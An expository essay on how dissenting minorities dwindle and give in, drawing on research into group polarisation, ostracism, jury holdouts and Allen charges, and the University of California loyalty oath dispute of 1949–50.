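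Yudkowsky's argument mainly loses its example of a group that came back stronger. His essay set out to explain why groups do this, but it may not happen often. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group whose failed prediction of an apocalypse reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm. If the doubters had left and the others had stayed as they were, average conviction should have risen, so the remaining members had probably lost some faith too. Yudkowsky also mentioned the Jehovah's Witnesses, who survived a failed prediction for 1975, but two studies found that failed predictions reduced their efforts to win converts. Groups that survive are also easier to study than groups that disappear. When Kelly checked five supposed survivors listed in an influential 1985 review, he found that two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many members and the fate of another was impossible to verify.

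The claim that doubters leave first holds up better. By the book's own count, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, were heavily committed, while 18 could "hardly be called members". One new follower went for a drink with her boyfriend after the saucers first failed to appear and never returned, and several others drifted away before the final deadline. The book is an unreliable source, but these departures weakened its case, so there was little reason to invent them. The arithmetic of the road example doesn't depend on Martin's group, but what happened to her group suggests that the committed members who remain may be too few, or too shaken, to keep going.

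### New recruits and like-minded company

Recruitment can restore a group's numbers without restoring its range of views. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations become more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, organisations choose applicants who seem to fit, and people leave if they turn out not to fit. If the four firm opponents of the road recruit four people who share their view, the group will again have eight members but no moderates.

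The same process can shrink a minority inside a larger organisation. Suppose a company of 100 people has 20 dissenters, and 10 of them leave. If the company replaces them with 10 supporters of its current policy, it will still have 100 staff but only 10 dissenters. This can happen without managers intending to screen anyone out, because people who dislike the policy are less likely to apply.

Schneider and colleagues tested part of the theory in 1998 with data on about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations. Managers in the same organisation had more similar personalities than chance would predict. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether hiring or departures made them alike, or whether they held similar opinions.

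The people who remain may then change their minds too. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking to each other, which psychologists call group polarisation. This can be reasonable if they learn new arguments. But *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2009) argues that people often behave as "Credulous Bayesians". A Bayesian revises beliefs in proportion to the strength of the evidence, but a credulous one gives too much weight to what other people say, for example when the speakers all rely on the same source, want approval or belong to an unrepresentative group.

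Departures make a group less representative. Before anyone left, each firm opponent of the road heard three people who shared their view and four who were milder. Afterwards, each hears only the three who agree. Someone who forgets why the others are missing may mistake the unanimity for new evidence and move from 8 to 9. If all four do, the group's average will have risen by three points, two because of who left and one because people changed their minds. Comparing each remaining member's answers before and after the departures would separate the two effects.

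Sunstein argues in *Going to Extremes* (2009) that separating people from the rest of society is a good way to create an extremist group. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had small groups of liberals from Boulder and separate groups of conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. These groups were like-minded from the start, however, whereas members of a group that has lost its moderates may still remember the moderates' arguments. It is unclear how much that would hold them back.

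## How sustained opposition wears people down

When dissenters leave, those who remain often have more work, because fewer people are left to read the majority's proposals, draft objections and argue in meetings. If four people divide up a 200-page plan, for example, each has to read more of it than they would in a larger group.

As an illustration, suppose that a group of dissenters has 24 hours of this work each week and shares it equally, and that each weekly hour adds five percentage points to a member's risk of giving up within a year.

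| Members | Weekly hours each | Yearly risk of giving up | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 15% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 30% | 1.2 |

The group loses a member about every ten months whatever its size. If the last four members still worked only two hours a week each, they would lose someone about every two and a half years. The risk of leaving could also rise faster than the hours, since many people can fit two hours a week around a job but not six. If working six hours a week meant a 60% yearly risk of leaving, the four would lose 2.4 people a year, twice as many as the original 12 did.

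Suppose 12 dissenters each spend two hours challenging the majority's proposals, and then their group shrinks to four. The four could keep to two hours each by dropping 16 of the 24 hours of work, but then nobody would challenge some of the proposals. Losing members can also strain a group's finances. A legal bill costs each person three times as much when four people share it instead of 12, and a fund for people who have lost their pay for refusing an oath runs out sooner when it has fewer donors.

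### From argument to rejection

In a 1951 experiment, Stanley Schachter found that groups turned against a dissenter who refused to change position. He also measured how they treated that person as the meeting went on. According to the University of Kentucky's *Chapter 6*, a textbook chapter on conformity, Schachter set up clubs of eight to ten people and gave them 45 minutes to decide what to do with a juvenile delinquent called Johnny Rocco. Three members of each club were confederates. One agreed with the group throughout. Another, the "slider", disagreed at first but gradually came to agree. The third, the "deviate", always argued for the option that most members opposed, usually a long jail sentence.

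The club members said little to the confederate who agreed with them. They addressed the slider about as much as the deviate at first, but less once the slider began to agree. In most clubs they talked to the deviate more and more. The talk rose and then fell only in clubs whose members were keen to belong and whose purpose fitted the discussion. Schachter had expected this pattern when a group gives up on someone. Members later nominated the deviate for the lowly correspondence committee more often than chance would predict, and for the prestigious executive committee less often. They did not penalize the slider in this way for having disagreed.

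Rejection is the most reliable of these findings. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists a 2014 replication by Eric Wesselmann and colleagues. Members again rejected the deviate when they voted, though the effect was smaller. Their pattern of talk resembled what Schachter found, but the committee result did not recur. High-school boys in the same exercise rejected the deviate less than Schachter's students had. More of the boys also changed their opinions during the discussion, on average moving slightly towards the deviate's view. A persistent dissenter can therefore persuade people who haven't yet made up their minds.

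According to the textbook, later researchers saw the content of the talk change too. Members first try to persuade the deviate. As time runs short, they ask the deviate to go along so that the group can finish, and eventually they may ignore the deviate. Each of Schachter's clubs met only once, and its deviate was playing a part. A dissenter on a permanent committee might go through this many times with the same colleagues.

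As a minority shrinks, the majority also has fewer people to be angry with. In a group of 40 with 12 dissenters, if each majority member snaps at one dissenter a week, each dissenter faces an average of about 2.3 angry remarks a week. If eight dissenters leave the group, the remaining four face seven each. If the eight join the majority instead and start snapping at dissenters too, the four face nine each. A lone dissenter on a jury may have to answer all eleven other jurors.

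*Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* reports two studies in which people felt more rejected when more of their group reacted angrily to them. Feeling rejected generally made people conform less, but it could make them conform more if they disagreed only slightly and expected the group to see their decision. Anger might therefore split a minority by making its milder members comply and pushing the firmer ones away from the group.

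### Years of being ignored

Ostracism, the psychological term for being ignored and excluded, seems to be common at work. *Italian validation of the workplace ostracism scale (WOS)* cites research in which 66% of employees had received the silent treatment over five years, and 29% said that others had left the room when they came in. These figures cover ostracism for any reason, not just dissent.

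The psychologist Kipling Williams proposed that people respond to ostracism in three stages. At first nearly everyone feels hurt. Then people try to make sense of what happened and to recover, for example by being more agreeable, lashing out or avoiding the group. If the ostracism continues and nothing they try works, they reach the third stage, resignation, and feel alienated, depressed, helpless and worthless. They may withdraw from others to avoid further rejection. A dissenter in this state would be unlikely to keep objecting, even if still convinced that the majority was wrong.

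Evidence for the first stage comes largely from experiments, many using a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. The third stage is harder to test because researchers can't ethically ostracise people for years. *Motivations for responses to ostracism* explains that Williams based this stage on interviews with chronically ostracised people and on related research. Lisa Zadro conducted 28 such interviews, in which people described accepting isolation and low self-worth. But they had volunteered, and people who were already withdrawn may have been easier to ostracise.

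Surveying the same people over time helps show whether exclusion comes before resignation. Marinucci (2020), in *Social Exclusion in Immigrants*, surveyed 112 asylum seekers and refugees in Italy three times, about three months apart. Those who felt more excluded at the start reported more resignation six months later, even after he accounted for their initial resignation, but there was no such effect at three months. Marinucci suggests that exclusion takes about six months to cause resignation. However, exclusion at the second survey also predicted resignation at the third, only three months later, so the exact timing is doubtful, especially as only 70 people completed the last survey.

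The effect also ran the other way, with people who were more resigned at the start feeling more excluded three months later. *Ostracism breeds depression* (Rudert, Janke and Greifeneder, 2021) reports that, in a representative panel of German adults, ostracism predicted diagnosed depression three years later, and depression predicted later ostracism. A dissenter could get caught in a loop in which colleagues avoid them because they seem miserable, and being avoided makes them more miserable.

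These studies support the link between long exclusion and depression better than the claim that exclusion eventually leads people to withdraw. Marinucci measured feelings, not whether people stopped taking part, and *Motivations for responses to ostracism* notes that few studies have examined withdrawal within Williams's model. *Ostracism in Everyday Life* offers some evidence from diaries and phone surveys, in which people reported ostracism two or three times a week on average. They tended to avoid others when it severely threatened their psychological needs, but were more likely to seek company after milder episodes. *Workplace loneliness and job turnover* followed 706 Japanese employees for six months and found that lonelier people were more likely to leave their jobs. But only 47 people left, and loneliness at work can have causes other than ostracism.

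### Exhaustion, fear and loss of hope

Dissenters who have stopped objecting may be too tired to continue, afraid of the consequences, or convinced that nothing will change. They may also have changed their minds. These cases look alike from the outside but call for different responses.

| Why the person stopped | What might bring the objection back |
|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Rest or a smaller share of the work |
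| Fear | Anonymity or protection from punishment |
| Loss of hope | A visible response to an earlier objection |
| Changed belief | New evidence, if anything |

Much of the research on activist burnout consists of interviews with people who have already burned out. For a study published in 2019, Paul Gorski interviewed 30 racial justice activists in the United States who had burned out. They blamed overwork and hostility from opponents, but also the way activists treated each other. This last cause is especially relevant to small groups, whose members cannot easily avoid a difficult ally. But Gorski had no comparison group of activists who kept going, so his interviews cannot show how common burnout is or which cause matters most.

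It is hard to tell from employee surveys what causes exhaustion. *Workplace ostracism in nursing*, a review, points out that most studies in its field questioned nurses only once. Ostracism may have caused the nurses' burnout and silence, or nurses who were already exhausted may have been more likely to notice and report ostracism.

People seem to stay silent out of hopelessness at least as often as out of fear of punishment. In 2003, Frances Milliken and two colleagues published interviews with 40 employees, and 85% of them had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss at least once. A quarter said speaking up would be pointless, and slightly fewer mentioned retaliation. More worried about a bad reputation or a damaged relationship, so social consequences mattered even where nobody expected formal punishment.

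Retaliation is still a real risk. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Some may have mistaken an ordinary setback for retaliation, and the people who suffered most may have left before the survey. In 2010, employees also said they cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about the consequences for themselves, so an employer that promises protection but never acts on reports may still receive few of them.

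When people have a safe way to speak, it is easier to tell whether they conform out of fear or because they have changed their minds. Taggart and Bedwell (2023), in *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, mention anonymous Twitter accounts on which employees of US public-lands agencies criticised government policy. These employees had evidently not changed their minds, whatever they said at work. The 12 agency employees Taggart and Bedwell interviewed described people who coped with a policy they disliked by asking to move to another project. A manager might mistake such a request for a change of interests and not realise that the project has lost a critic.

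Loss of hope is harder to distinguish from changed belief, because people who can't reach a goal often start to value it less. In *Goal adjustment processes as coping responses to a blocked goal*, Rühs, Greve and Kappes (2025) had 188 people bond with a new group and then excluded some of them from a ball game with it. The excluded participants thought they had less chance of belonging, cared less about belonging and rated the group lower. In a later game, they favoured new players over those who had excluded them. But they still preferred their own group on a test of automatic associations, which measures how quickly people link the group with good or bad words.

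The experiment was short and was about belonging rather than opinions, but a tired dissenter might similarly decide that a lost cause was never very important. Rühs and colleagues also describe "frozen goals", which people stop pursuing but still care about. People may resume these goals when their chances improve, so it is worth asking former objectors what they would do if they thought they could win.

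### What keeps people going

Opposition does not wear everyone down. Pressure can strengthen resistance, because people who feel a group is threatening their freedom may try to defend that freedom, a response the psychologist Jack Brehm called reactance in 1966. Some of the employees in Taggart and Bedwell's study responded to policies they disliked by working harder than their jobs required. Only 12 of the 107 people invited took part in the study, and many of those 12 said it was a relief to have someone listen, so the sample probably favours people who wanted to talk about dissent.

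The best evidence that shared commitment can last comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. White supremacists murdered three of the campaign's workers as it began. Two decades later, the sociologist Doug McAdam traced 212 people who had gone and 118 accepted applicants who had stayed away. Those who had gone had remained more politically active, especially if they had kept up ties with other volunteers. They may have been more committed from the start, but the dangerous summer had not exhausted them for good. However, the campaign was short and they had hundreds of companions, while a few dissenters in an office may have to keep objecting for years with only each other for support.

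Small successes may help too. Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer collected daily diaries from 238 people working on company projects and found that their best days were usually those when they made progress, even if it was minor. A good mood may also have helped them make progress, and most were not fighting their employers. Still, dissenters who can't stop a project might last longer if they also pursue something they can win, such as an extra safety test.

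Contact with people outside the minority may reduce the harm of exclusion. In Marinucci's study, exclusion did less harm to asylum seekers whose ties with Italians grew over the six months, and more harm to those whose ties with other immigrants grew. He found a similar pattern among 2,206 immigrant teenagers in four European countries, measuring exclusion by whom classmates said they would not sit next to. This suggests that dissenters should keep up friendships with the majority and not rely only on each other. But the findings are about immigrants, not dissenters, and these friendships may also give dissenters a reason to stay quiet.

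At least one randomised trial has tested regular meetings with colleagues in paid time, though among doctors rather than dissenters. In the trial, held at the Mayo Clinic and published in 2014, 74 doctors received an hour of paid time every other week, and those in the treatment group spent it in small discussion groups for nine months. They became less emotionally detached from their patients, and the improvement lasted for a year after the groups ended. The groups had no clear effect on stress, depression or job satisfaction. Because the comparison group received the same paid hour, the trial could not show whether paid time helps by itself.

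The argument for sharing and rotating the work is mainly arithmetic. Rotation gives people a rest but does not reduce the total work. If the four dissenters in the first example took turns taking a month off, the other three would each work eight hours a week instead of six. Paying someone to do 16 of the 24 hours would bring all four back to two hours each, but an employer that paid for this help could also stop paying.

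## How juries bring holdouts into line

Colleagues can usually outvote a tired dissenter, but a criminal jury in the United States generally needs a unanimous verdict, so one holdout can block the decision. If nobody gives way, the jury "hangs", the judge declares a mistrial, and prosecutors may try the defendant again. Hung juries are rare. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that 5.5% of juries hung in 3,576 criminal trials that judges reported on in the 1950s. In *The Hung Jury*, Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues give an average of 6.2% for state courts in large urban areas in the late 1990s.

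Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from two urban courts to reconstruct how each jury had first voted. Most hung juries had started out substantially divided, even if only one or two holdouts remained at the end. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that these last holdouts had needed "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations". Asch's subjects, by contrast, gave in about as often after their ally defected as if they had never had one. A juror's former allies may have given the juror arguments to keep using, whereas Asch's confederates only named a line. Having allies early may also indicate a close case, in which holding out is more reasonable. Kalven and Zeisel had too few hung juries to tell these explanations apart.

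### First votes in death penalty cases

Sundby, in *War and Peace in the Jury Room*, studied 37 California juries that had already convicted someone of murder and had to choose between death and life in prison without parole. He drew on interviews, about three hours long on average, with 152 of the jurors. Only three of the juries agreed on the first ballot. The number of first votes for life predicted the sentence closely:

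| First votes for life | Life sentences | Death sentences | Hung juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

A minority of four or five jurors who wanted a life sentence could win over the whole jury. By contrast, no jury with a majority for life on the first vote chose death. One jury chose death after five first votes for it, but five other members were undecided and two had voted for life. Sundby found the same asymmetry when he added cases from South Carolina. Juries with nine or more first votes for death chose it in all 35 cases, those with eight in 10 of 16, and those with seven or fewer in two of 39. In South Carolina, however, the defendant automatically receives a life sentence if the jury can't agree, so supporters of life there could win by refusing to change their votes.

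The thresholds look sharper than so few cases can support. If five votes for life succeeded only 80% of the time, 14 successes in 14 cases would still occur about once in 23 tries. A minority that had shrunk below four could also still win. On two California juries, supporters of life were down to three and two members at one point, but they held out and eventually won everyone over. In both cases, fewer than nine jurors had voted for death on the first ballot, so Sundby suspects some of the later votes for death were "soft".

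### How majorities win over the last holdouts

The juries that chose death dealt with their holdouts in much the same way. First, the majority united. As its members repeated the arguments to each other, many came to see death as the only correct answer, and one compared a holdout to someone who denies that five times five is 25. They then looked for reasons why anyone would disagree, and decided that the holdouts were too emotional, naive about criminals or secretly opposed to the death penalty.

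Next, the majority isolated the holdouts by repeatedly asking them to justify themselves. Other jurors reminded them that they had sworn during jury selection that they could impose a death sentence, and warned that they would be to blame for a hung jury. Many juries listed the arguments for life and death on a chart. This could weaken the case for life, because it turned a defendant's gradual descent into mental illness or crime into a list of separate items that each looked minor. On one jury, a lone holdout asked for some space, so the others put her in a corner while they read or chatted, and the next vote was unanimous.

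Holdouts who gave in often said they had begun to wonder whether they had misunderstood the law. Many changed their votes after a break rather than at the height of an argument. The other jurors then welcomed them with hugs, pats on the back and sometimes tears. A few juries rehearsed the moment when the judge would ask each juror to confirm the verdict, because they feared that a former holdout would waver in front of the defendant.

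Isolating holdouts did not always work. In a Louisiana case that Sundby recounts, ten jurors who wanted a death sentence shut out the two who wanted a life sentence for about three days. One of the two became so distressed that she vomited, but the jury still chose a life sentence.

Sundby argues that holdouts for life almost never voted for death unless the majority had convinced them that it was the right sentence. One said the chart gave her reasons she could accept. Holdouts for death more often gave in without being persuaded. They could accept life in prison as a severe punishment, and many mainly wanted to avoid another trial. Some were still furious when he interviewed them. Two juries helped their holdouts save face by agreeing that the case for death was stronger but choosing mercy anyway.

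These accounts rest on jurors' memories, and Sundby had accounts from an average of only about four jurors per case. Jurors who helped send someone to death row have a strong reason to remember being convinced, and those who were in the majority have a reason to remember persuading others gently. The claim that holdouts for life were truly persuaded is therefore less certain than the vote counts. Asking jurors privately for their views before and after deliberations would test the claim better.

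### Private dissent behind a unanimous verdict

Waters and Hans came closer to such a test in *A Jury of One*, using questionnaires that jurors filled in after 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Jurors reported what verdict they would have reached as a "one-person jury". On 38% of the juries, at least one member would have decided differently from the jury's overall outcome. The share rose to 46% when Waters and Hans looked only at the first charge, and to 54% when they used the jury's final vote. Among individual jurors, only about 10% were dissenters by the strictest measure, well below the more than a third that Ye and colleagues cite.

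Most juries with dissenters had only one or two, but half of the hung juries had three or more. Of the 351 dissenters, 82 held out until their jury hung and 269 went along with the others. Dissenters who wanted to acquit held out 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those who wanted to convict. Jurors may find it easier to acquit someone they think is guilty than to convict someone whose guilt they doubt.

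Not all of the 269 jurors were hiding their real opinions. Some may have answered with the view they held before deliberations, since more than 40% of the 269 said they had changed their minds during them, compared with about a quarter of other jurors. Others may have followed a law they thought unfair, complying with the judge's instructions more than with their fellow jurors.

About 37% of majority jurors had used a secret ballot, compared with 47% of dissenters who went along with the majority and 53% of those who held out. Among dissenters who favoured acquittal, the link between secret ballots and holding out remained after Waters and Hans adjusted for other factors, such as how certain the jurors had been. A secret first vote may help dissenters hold out by showing them that they have allies before anyone can pressure them. But juries that are already quarrelling may be more likely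 to choose a secret ballot, so the link does not prove that secrecy protects dissent.

An open vote can also harden positions on both sides. One of Sundby's juries delayed its sentencing vote because its members had learned, while deciding on guilt, that people found it very hard to change an announced vote. Secrecy might therefore also help a minority by making it easier for members of the majority to switch.

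Having time to speak seemed to matter less. Waters and Hans asked jurors whether they'd had enough time to express their views. Dissenters who went along with the majority gave an average rating of 6.1 out of 7, and holdouts gave 6.3. The difference was significant only for dissenters who favoured acquittal, and only after adjustment for other factors. Holding out also prolongs discussion, so the extra time may partly result from resistance.

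### Do small minorities yield because they are wrong?

A lone juror may give in because the evidence is overwhelming. Strong evidence leaves few people in the minority at the first vote and gives them good reason to reconsider. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, juries hung in 10% of cases that judges considered close. When the evidence clearly favoured one side, they hung in only 2% of easy cases and 5% of complex ones. Hans and colleagues found no hung juries among the cases that jurors rated least ambiguous.

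The dissenters who went along also seem to have been less sure of their position. On average, they rated the strength of the prosecution's case at 4.0 out of 7, closer to the majority's 4.5 than to the holdouts' 2.9, and they found the case harder to decide than either group did. But they gave these ratings after the trial, when someone who had just given in might have wanted to think the case was difficult.

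The initial majority does not always win. Hans and colleagues report that 11 of 89 juries with a strong initial majority for conviction acquitted, while 3 of 71 with a strong initial majority for acquittal convicted. These reversals show that a small minority can have a persuasive case, but not that it was right, since nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty.

Some jurors also yield before the first vote, so it does not record their original view. About four in ten jurors told the researchers that their first ballot came in the middle of the deliberations or later. By then, a minority of five might already have shrunk to two. The strong link between first votes and verdicts therefore does not show, as Kalven and Zeisel believed it did, that discussion hardly matters.

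Researchers can separate the effect of the strength of the evidence from that of the minority's size by showing many juries the same trial. Roper (1980), in *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, did this with 110 mock juries. He recruited 928 people from the jury rolls of a Kentucky county and showed them, in a courtroom, a 90-minute video based on a murder trial that had ended in a hung jury. The juries could deliberate for as long as they liked.

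Among juries with a clear initial majority, that majority's choice prevailed in 15 of the 17 with a single dissenter, and the other two hung. Of the 37 with two or more dissenters, the majority prevailed in 21, the minority won in six, and ten hung. All the juries had seen the same evidence, so differences between cases can't explain the larger minorities' success. However, most of those minorities were on larger juries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an ally.

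### One dissenter among six or two among twelve

Roper designed the experiment to examine *Williams v. Florida*, a 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed states to use six-person juries. The Court saw no discernible difference between the results of six- and 12-member juries. Two dissenters against ten make up the same share of a jury as one against five, but each of the two has an ally, which greatly strengthened resistance in Asch's experiments.

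Larger juries are also more likely to contain such a pair. Suppose one person in six would disagree with the majority about a case. A randomly chosen jury of six would then have a 26% chance of including at least two dissenters, compared with 62% for a jury of 12. In Roper's closely balanced case, 33% of six-person juries had a first-ballot minority of two or more, compared with 80% of juries with ten to 12 members.

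The rest of his results don't clearly support either side. Six-person and 12-person juries both convicted in 41% of the cases in which they reached a verdict. The larger juries hung more often, but the difference was significant only when he included juries without a clear first majority. When juries with a minority of at least two reached a verdict, the minority won in three of five six-person juries but only one of 19 12-person juries. A minority of two has four people to persuade on a jury of six and ten on a jury of 12. An ally may therefore help people to resist, while their share of the group matters more when they try to win, although five six-person juries are too few to be confident about this.

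Research on real trials is less favourable to large juries. Crone (2026), in *“Chipping Away” at Chip Smith*, cites a review in which most studies found no detectable difference in mistrial rates between six-person and 12-person juries. That comparison could miss effects on private dissent, though, because mistrial records don't show when a dissenter gives in.

In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that five jurors were too few for serious criminal cases. Justice Harry Blackmun relied heavily on studies that found disadvantages in smaller juries. As Roper points out, these studies mostly compared six jurors with 12, and none compared five with six. They gave the Court more reason to reconsider *Williams* than to stop at six. Justice Lewis Powell admitted that the line between five and six was hard to justify but said that the Court had to draw one somewhere.

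The Supreme Court may now change how small a criminal jury can be. In June 2026 it agreed to hear the appeal of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom a six-person jury had convicted of practising with a suspended licence. Five other states also use six-person juries in some criminal trials (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*). Florida says it has roughly 5,000 convictions pending on direct appeal (State of Florida, 2026, *Kian v. Florida Brief in Opposition*). The justices have since let the federal government join the oral argument (Law360, *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size*).

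Psychology may not decide the case. Kian's lawyers argue that "jury" meant 12 people when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment in 1791, and that later social science cannot change this. Justice Neil Gorsuch had already criticized *Williams* for relying on "bad social science" (The Washington Times, 2024). A ruling for Kian on historical grounds would give more dissenters a chance of having an ally, but it would not settle how much an ally helps.

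### Unanimity and the "dynamite charge"

Under a unanimity rule, a minority of jurors can block a verdict until its last member gives in. Under a rule that accepts a vote of 10–2, three dissenters on a jury of 12 can no longer do so once one of them switches sides. Oregon and Louisiana long convicted people on such votes, and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1972. It reversed itself in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which requires unanimous convictions for serious offences in state courts.

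Justice William Douglas, who dissented in 1972, objected that a jury can stop listening to its minority once it has enough votes. In the research that Hans and colleagues review, juries with a majority rule assess the evidence less thoroughly, which supports his objection. Kalven and Zeisel found that juries in Oregon and Louisiana hung about half as often as those elsewhere. But they had only 64 trials from the two states, so the lower rate is based on about two hung juries.

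The unanimity rule also gives other jurors a reason to press the last holdout, and judges sometimes add to the pressure. When a jury reports that it can't agree, the judge may send it back with an instruction called an Allen charge, after an 1896 Supreme Court case, or a "dynamite charge". In Connecticut's version, the Chip Smith charge, the judge asks dissenters to consider whether their opinion is reasonable when so many equally honest and intelligent people have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence. The judge also tells jurors, "Do not ever change your mind just because other jurors see things differently".

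In the first part of the charge, the judge asks dissenters to treat the majority's size as evidence. This is sensible if the others reached their views independently, but by this stage jurors may have spent days influencing each other. The judge does not ask the majority to reconsider in the same way. Some dissenters may also conclude that the judge thinks they are wrong, even though the judge may not know which side they are on.

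Crone describes a 1990 experiment by Saul Kassin and two colleagues in which mock jurors sat in separate cubicles and exchanged notes about a tax case. The notes they received were fake and led each juror to believe the group was split 3–1. Among those who heard a dynamite charge, jurors in the minority were more likely to change their votes than those in the majority. Outnumbered jurors might well do this without any instruction. But minority jurors who heard the charge also imagined more pressure from the other jurors and felt more from the judge than those who didn't hear it, although the notes were the same.

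Judges can also repeat the charge. In the 2001 Connecticut case *State v. Feliciano*, a judge gave it three times, including after learning that the jury was split 11–1. The jury convicted, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict because it considered the wording more important than the number of repetitions. The US Supreme Court has never ruled that Allen charges are always coercive, but it has forbidden judges to tell jurors they must reach a decision.

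Several states, including Louisiana, Arizona, Hawaii and Idaho, have banned the charge. Others use an American Bar Association model that asks every juror to be willing to reconsider and does not mention a minority. Massachusetts addresses jurors for conviction and jurors for acquittal separately, so that both sides have to examine their doubts. Crone wants Connecticut to stop singling out dissenters, limit how often judges may repeat the charge and require them to use the approved wording.

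Better-worded instructions may not remove all the pressure. California's highest court disapproved of the Allen charge in 1977, yet Sundby's jurors felt their judges wanted a verdict. One remembered the message as "you'll be here until the cows come home". Some judges refused to explain what would happen if the jury hung, and a number of holdouts for a death sentence gave in because they feared a hung jury might let the defendant escape his murder conviction. In California, a hung jury at the penalty stage would have left the conviction in place, so a plain answer from the judge could have removed that fear.

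## Holdout communities that collapsed and that lasted

A juror who holds out usually returns to the same job and friends when the trial ends. Professors and pastors who defy the institution that employs them can lose their salaries, and the dispute may go on for years. How long they can keep resisting depends partly on who pays them, where they can meet, whether new people join, and whether outsiders help.

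### A new oath at the University of California

In March 1949 Robert Gordon Sproul, president of the University of California, asked its governing board, the Regents, to approve an oath for university staff. Staff would have to swear that they did not believe in, belong to or support any organisation that advocated overthrowing the US government. A state senator, Jack Tenney, was promoting a set of anti-communist bills, and Sproul apparently hoped that an oath would keep the legislature out of the university's affairs. The Regents approved the oath unanimously with little discussion. According to the Free Speech Movement Archives' *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California*, the faculty did not see the wording until 12 June.

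Two days later, about 500 professors met at Berkeley and asked the Regents to delete or revise the oath. The psychologist Edward Tolman said he would not sign it as it stood. Innis (2002) writes that many were more surprised to hear the same from Ernst Kantorowicz, a conservative historian of the Middle Ages who had lived under the Nazis. Kantorowicz warned that oaths change after people have accepted them. On 24 June the Regents changed the oath to require staff to swear that they were not members of the Communist Party.

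A faculty committee had suggested a milder version to Sproul, and some of its members thought they had the power to bargain. Most professors came back from summer holidays believing the matter was settled, but the smaller group who still refused to sign said the committee had "sold" them "down the river".

The university also withheld pay from non-signers that summer. Sproul wanted the signed oaths by 1 October, and about half of the faculty had signed by the end of August, according to *Panofsky Agonistes* (Jackson, 2008). In September both sections of the Academic Senate, the faculty's governing body, unanimously rejected the special oath. Many professors who needed the money still signed as the deadline arrived. The Regents then let the deadline pass and released the year's appointment letters to those who had not signed.

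The non-signers therefore held the majority view of the oath, but only a minority was willing to risk refusing to sign. Many signers went on criticising the oath in public, so they did not engage in preference falsification. Clark Kerr, later the university's president, signed it and supported the colleagues who refused.

### "Sign or get out"

On 24 February 1950 the Regents voted 12–6 to dismiss anyone who had not signed the loyalty oath by 30 April. They announced that 86.5% had already signed. *Fight on California Oath Continues* (Green, Jacobs and colleagues, 1950) reported this as a share of the 4,000 faculty. But according to *UC demands employees, faculty members sign loyalty oath against communism* (Shetty, 2018), professors complained at the time that the figure included janitors, policemen and guards. The dean of chemistry said the Regents had ignored a request for the number of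 professors. Anyone willing to hold out only if enough others did too had no reliable way to find out how many were holding out.

At first the ultimatum united the faculty. About 150 people at a Berkeley meeting on 27 February resolved to stand together and accept dismissal, and started a defence fund. Some colleagues who had already signed considered withdrawing their signatures.

In a secret mail ballot in March, the faculty voted 1,025 to 268 to support the university's policy of not employing Communists, and rejected the special oath by a similar margin. Faculty leaders had promoted the first proposition on the understanding that the Regents would accept it in place of individual oaths. Instead, John Francis Neylan, the Regent who pushed hardest for the oath, presented the result as support for his position. The Regents split 10–10 on withdrawing the ultimatum, so it stood. The ballot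 also made the non-signers' position harder to explain, since they were refusing to disavow a party that most of their colleagues had just voted to exclude.

An alumni committee then proposed a compromise, which the Regents accepted 21 to 1 on 21 April. The compromise abolished the separate oath but put a similar statement into the employment contract. Non-signers could explain their reasons to a faculty committee, but the Regents would make the final decision.

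By the new deadline in mid-May, all but 412 of the university's 9,919 employees had signed. If the Regents' earlier figure also covered all employees, the share refusing had fallen from 13.5% to about 4% in less than three months. The compromise probably removed people with milder objections from the protest, much as selective exit does, but they stayed at the university.

### Dismissals and a victory in court

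Two faculty committees heard 79 non-signers. The northern committee wanted to know whether its 52 non-signers were Communists, and recommended keeping the 47 who cooperated. The southern committee asked its 27 for their reasons and was satisfied with all but one. A timeline by Steve Finacom, reprinted in *American academicians discarded their Akujanji (Loyalty Oath), 1954* (2008), lists 81 cases instead of 79.

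On 23 June the Regents dismissed 157 other employees, few of them regular faculty, who had neither signed nor asked for a hearing. North Korea invaded South Korea two days later, and public feeling against the non-signers grew. On 21 July the Regents voted 10–9 to keep the professors whom the committees and Sproul had recommended, 39 of whom still had not signed. According to an essay from the UC Irvine School of Humanities, Neylan then switched his vote to the winning side, which entitled him to ask for another vote. In August the Regents voted 12–10 to reverse the decision and gave the professors ten days to sign. By most accounts they dismissed 31 people, though the Free Speech Movement Archives' history gives 32.

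The figures 150, 79 and 31 count different groups, so they don't show how much the resistance shrank. The first is the attendance at a meeting on one campus, the second covers hearings in both halves of the state and includes people outside the Senate, and the third counts only Senate members. A fairer comparison starts with the 62 Senate members whom the committees and Sproul wanted to keep. By July, 39 of them were still refusing, and at the end 31 or 32 were, so about half gave in after their own colleagues had cleared them.

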